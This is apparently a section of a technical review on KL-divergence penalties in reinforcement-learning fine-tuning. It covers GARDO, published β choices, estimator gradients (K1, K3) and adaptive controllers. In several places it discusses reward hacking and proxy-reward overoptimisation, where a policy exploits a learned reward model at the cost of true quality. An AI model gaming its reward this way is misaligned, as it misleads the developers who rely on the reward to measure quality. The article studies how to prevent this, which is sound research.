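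A second test, in which a small GPT-2 model completed film reviews as positively as possible, offers weaker support. Elastic Reset scored 0.611 for sentiment and PPO scored 0.596, each with an error of 0.02, and sentiment was also the training reward.

### Penalising only the doubtful cases

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a method for image generators, applies the KL penalty only where the reward looks suspicious. It also resets the reference model and adds a bonus for varied images.

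GARDO finds suspicious images by comparing the training reward with two other reward models. An image's uncertainty score is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward minus the average share it beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the others has a score of 0.70. If it beat 90% and 80% on the others, its score would be 0.10. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest scores.

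In one experiment, He and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for rendering text legibly. The table shows the results after 600 steps, with three measures of image quality that were not used in training.

| Method | Text accuracy (proxy reward) | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 28.0 | 8.32 |
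| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run's proxy reward and scored better on all three measures of image quality. An earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run might have had equally good images, but probably with less accurate text. The ordinary penalty scored slightly higher than GARDO on two of the quality measures and lower on text, as would be expected of a run that had moved less from the reference model. He and colleagues compare the methods at equal numbers of steps rather than equal KL distances, so GARDO's place on a gold–KL plot is unknown.

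The paper also reports two quality measures as unseen, but they come from the same two reward models used to decide which images to penalise. Without the diversity bonus, the gated penalty and resets still gave a text accuracy of 0.91 and an HPSv3 score of 9.22.

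## How developers use and implement the penalty

Most published training recipes give a value of β or report that the developer left the penalty out. Few compare the two choices, and each recipe shows only what worked well enough for one team with one reward and one set of other settings, so recipes are weak evidence about whether a penalty beats early stopping. They do show that many developers stopped using the penalty once they could check answers automatically. Experiments on how to implement the penalty are more informative, because the same β can have very different effects in different software.

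### Early recipes

Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their main summarisation runs, OpenAI set it to 0.02 for InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001. At a KL distance of 100 nats, these penalties would subtract 5, 2 and 0.1 points of reward. The third penalty is almost nothing, since a lead of 0.1 points means a predicted 52.5% chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues, whose policies typically stayed under 100 nats, wrote that the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". They based this judgement on the size of the term rather than on a test.

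The InstructGPT team tested several values of the KL coefficient β. Human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. But they plotted ratings against β rather than KL distance, so the results don't show whether an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run would have done as well as the best penalised one.

They also found that a larger penalty did not fix the model's losses on some standard tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, after training on human preferences. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β as far as 2, 100 times their usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the model still did not recover its scores on the two tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates restored the scores with little loss of reward. A likely reason is that the penalty measures movement only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning,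 while the pretraining text covers far more of what the model could do before.

### Training on checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the reward model with a rule that checks the answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that plain PPO with such a rule and no KL penalty was enough to improve reasoning. Its 32-billion-parameter model outscored DeepSeek's comparable R1-Zero model on three benchmarks with a tenth as many training steps. The two projects differed in other ways, so the comparison does not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

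*Echo Chamber* (2025) credits DAPO, another reasoning system from 2025, with proposing the same change, and includes a small comparison of its own. In PPO runs on 150-million-parameter models, coefficients of 0 and 0.001 gave about the same performance. The models had seen several styles of worked solution in pretraining. At both of these coefficients they settled on one style, written as code, but at the higher coefficient of 0.01 they did not.

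Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models whose developers dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards. They attribute the trend to concerns that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and cite Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment for the second concern. They warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model.

Some of the newest recipes omit the penalty entirely. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says that the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI uses neither a penalty nor a reference policy for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3. He also reports a result from TMax, a 2026 recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled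 on β = 0.

An accurate reward weakens the case for a KL penalty or early stopping. In the ideal case, gold reward changes with the tilt at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and gold reward. If the two rewards are identical, that covariance is a variance, which is never negative. Gold reward then never falls as the tilt increases, and a policy that stops early has only learned less. The arithmetic experiments are consistent with this, since the penalty helped when a language model graded the answers but not when a rule did.

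A rule is accurate only about what it checks, however. A policy trained on mathematics can still lose other skills, as InstructGPT did.

These runs are still constrained when β = 0. Agents that use tools may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and the policy can change while they work. The software that computes probabilities may also differ slightly between generation and training. Lambert reports that the main danger is now a gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the text. In TMax, instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. GLM-5, Kimi and a 2026 variant of PPO called DPPO all leave a token out of the update when the two policies differ too much on it. This serves roughly the same purpose as PPO's clip, which was also active in the 2022 runs without a penalty.

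### Four ways to compute one penalty

The usual sample estimate of KL divergence, the log ratio, is known as K1. A popular alternative is K3:

K1 = log(π(y)/π₀(y))

K3 = π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The K1 and K3 estimators both average to the correct KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. In practice, the software computes them token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this spreads the penalty over the tokens, while the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response.

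Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. When the parameters change, the policy writes different responses, and the estimate for each response changes too. For an estimate K, the full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇E[K] = E[K · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇K]

If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward, the optimiser treats K as a fixed number and uses only the first term. If the developer adds the penalty to the loss, as GRPO does, the software differentiates K but not the sampling, and uses only the second term.

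For K1, the second term is zero on average because probabilities add up to 1. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient when used in the reward. When used in the loss, it applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. For K3, the second term is the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reversed penalty that Zhang and Ba identified in GRPO. Using K3 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient minus the reversed one.

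In the first three-response example, training cut A from 60% to 30% and raised C from 10% to 40%. The table shows how the versions differ for this C-heavy policy, giving each version's average push on the softmax parameter of each response, with β = 1. The last column summarises the training runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

| Version | A | B | C | Trained language models |
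|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward (correct) | +0.31 | +0.10 | −0.42 | Stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in reward | +0.01 | +0.10 | −0.12 | Collapsed |
| K3 in loss | +0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | Stable |

Using K3 in the reward can also push the policy in the wrong direction. If a response is a hundredth as likely as under the reference policy, its K1 is −4.6, so the penalty becomes a bonus that makes the response more likely again, whereas its K3 is +94.4, so the penalty makes the response even less likely. This may be why those runs collapsed, though Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.

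### What the versions did in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems. They used a rule to check the answers and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They made one update per batch, so every response came from the current policy.

With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With K1 in the loss, Qwen was unstable at two of the four β values and Llama at three. Where Qwen stayed stable, it performed about as well as with no penalty, which is expected because the penalty's gradient averages zero. With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β.

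They then compared the two stable versions after 250 steps. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on two mathematics tests and on college science questions, which were not part of the training.

| Version | MATH500 | MATH² | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 10.3% | 17.3% |
| K1 in reward, β = 0.05 | 64.0% | 36.4% | 50.8% | 43.1% | 64.7% |
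| K3 in loss, β = 0.05 | 61.3% | 33.7% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| K1 in reward, β = 0.1 | 61.4% | 34.6% | 41.9% | 35.3% | 51.7% |
| K3 in loss, β = 0.1 | 58.8% | 32.0% | 35.0% | 28.6% | 42.5% |

At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use versions with correct gradients by default.

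Correct gradients may not fully explain the gap. For Qwen, K3 in the loss at β = 0.05 did about as well as K1 in the reward at β = 0.1 (the second and third trained rows of the table). Lower values of β gave higher accuracy with both versions, so K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the model more at a given β. Shah and colleagues did not compare the versions at equal KL distance.

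Another of their tests gives more direct evidence for using correct gradients. Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so even K3 gives the correct gradient. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, Qwen scored 59% on biology with K3 in both places and 44% with K3 in the loss alone. But it scored 52% with K1 in the reward, which has the same average gradient as K3 in both places. Several points of the difference therefore seem to come from sampling noise or chance.

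The ideal theory doesn't explain why raising β from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered accuracy. If a right answer earns one point, the tilted policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000, which should be enough to solve all but the hardest problems. The runs had probably not converged after 250 steps, and the stronger penalty had slowed them down.

A penalty was more useful when training ran asynchronously, with the policy updating while other machines generated text with older copies of it. With a long delay and β = 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable on mathematics and on a number puzzle, while runs with no penalty were unstable. None of the four versions has a correct gradient in this setting, so the benefit did not depend on having one. An unstable run may still contain a good checkpoint from before it became unstable, but Shah and colleagues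 compare the final checkpoints of the stable versions only with each other.

### A possible source of the sensitivity

These results suggest one reason the 2022 overlap depended on hyperparameters. Three teams could all report β = 0.05 while the first applied the intended penalty, the second applied the reversed one and the third added only noise. The second team's policies would leave the tilted family, and its gold curves could separate. The third team's gold curves would overlap because its penalised and unpenalised runs had the same average gradient. Gao and colleagues' result cannot have arisen that way, since their penalised runs settled at smaller KL distances.

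Other settings change the effective strength of the penalty. The original version of GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the policy gets right half the time and 0.3 on one it gets right 90% of the time. A nominal β of 0.04 then acts like 0.02 on the first prompt and 0.012 on the second. The number of updates per batch also matters, as the Qwen collapses showed. Nobody has repeated the 2022 test with different versions of the penalty, so this explanation remains a guess.

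### The practical costs

To decide when to stop early, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the proxy reward. Bai and colleagues describe human comparisons of successive checkpoints as the rigorous way to measure quality, but slow and expensive. Even with 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, and the developer has to repeat the comparisons for each checkpoint. For tasks with checkable answers, the developer can instead measure accuracy on held-out problems at almost no cost.

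A developer who uses a penalty still has to choose β, and the proxy reward is no better a guide to that than to when to stop training. Choosing β also takes more computing than choosing a stopping point. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy, so trying five values of β would take about 1,600, whereas a single unpenalised run passes through a range of distances from the reference model. The penalty also requires the reference model to score every response.

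A β that works well for one reward may not suit another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that flattens the highest reward scores, so the policy gains little from improving responses that are already good. Training on the flattened scores required smaller values of β to reach the same KL distance as training on the original scores.

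A penalised run settles, so the developer does not have to stop it at the right moment. The penalty can also prevent a run from failing early. In *SuperHF* (2023), a sweep of ten penalty coefficients (β) gave an average test reward of −2.86 with no penalty, −1.85 at β = 0.2 and −2.13 at β = 0.4. *SuperHF* attributes the poor results at low β to unstable training. The researchers averaged the last 50 batches of each run and had tuned the other settings for their best penalised run, so the sweep is better evidence of how much β matters than that a penalty is necessary.

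Ziegler and colleagues avoided choosing β directly. They set a target KL distance, and after each update a controller adjusted the coefficient:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here e is the fraction by which the current distance exceeds the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the policy stays at twice the target distance, β rises by 2% per update and doubles after about 35 updates. Runs with different seeds then end at similar distances, which makes them easier to compare. The developer still has to choose the target, just as they would have to choose a KL limit for early stopping. Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small fixed β or, in much reasoning training, dropped the KL penalty.
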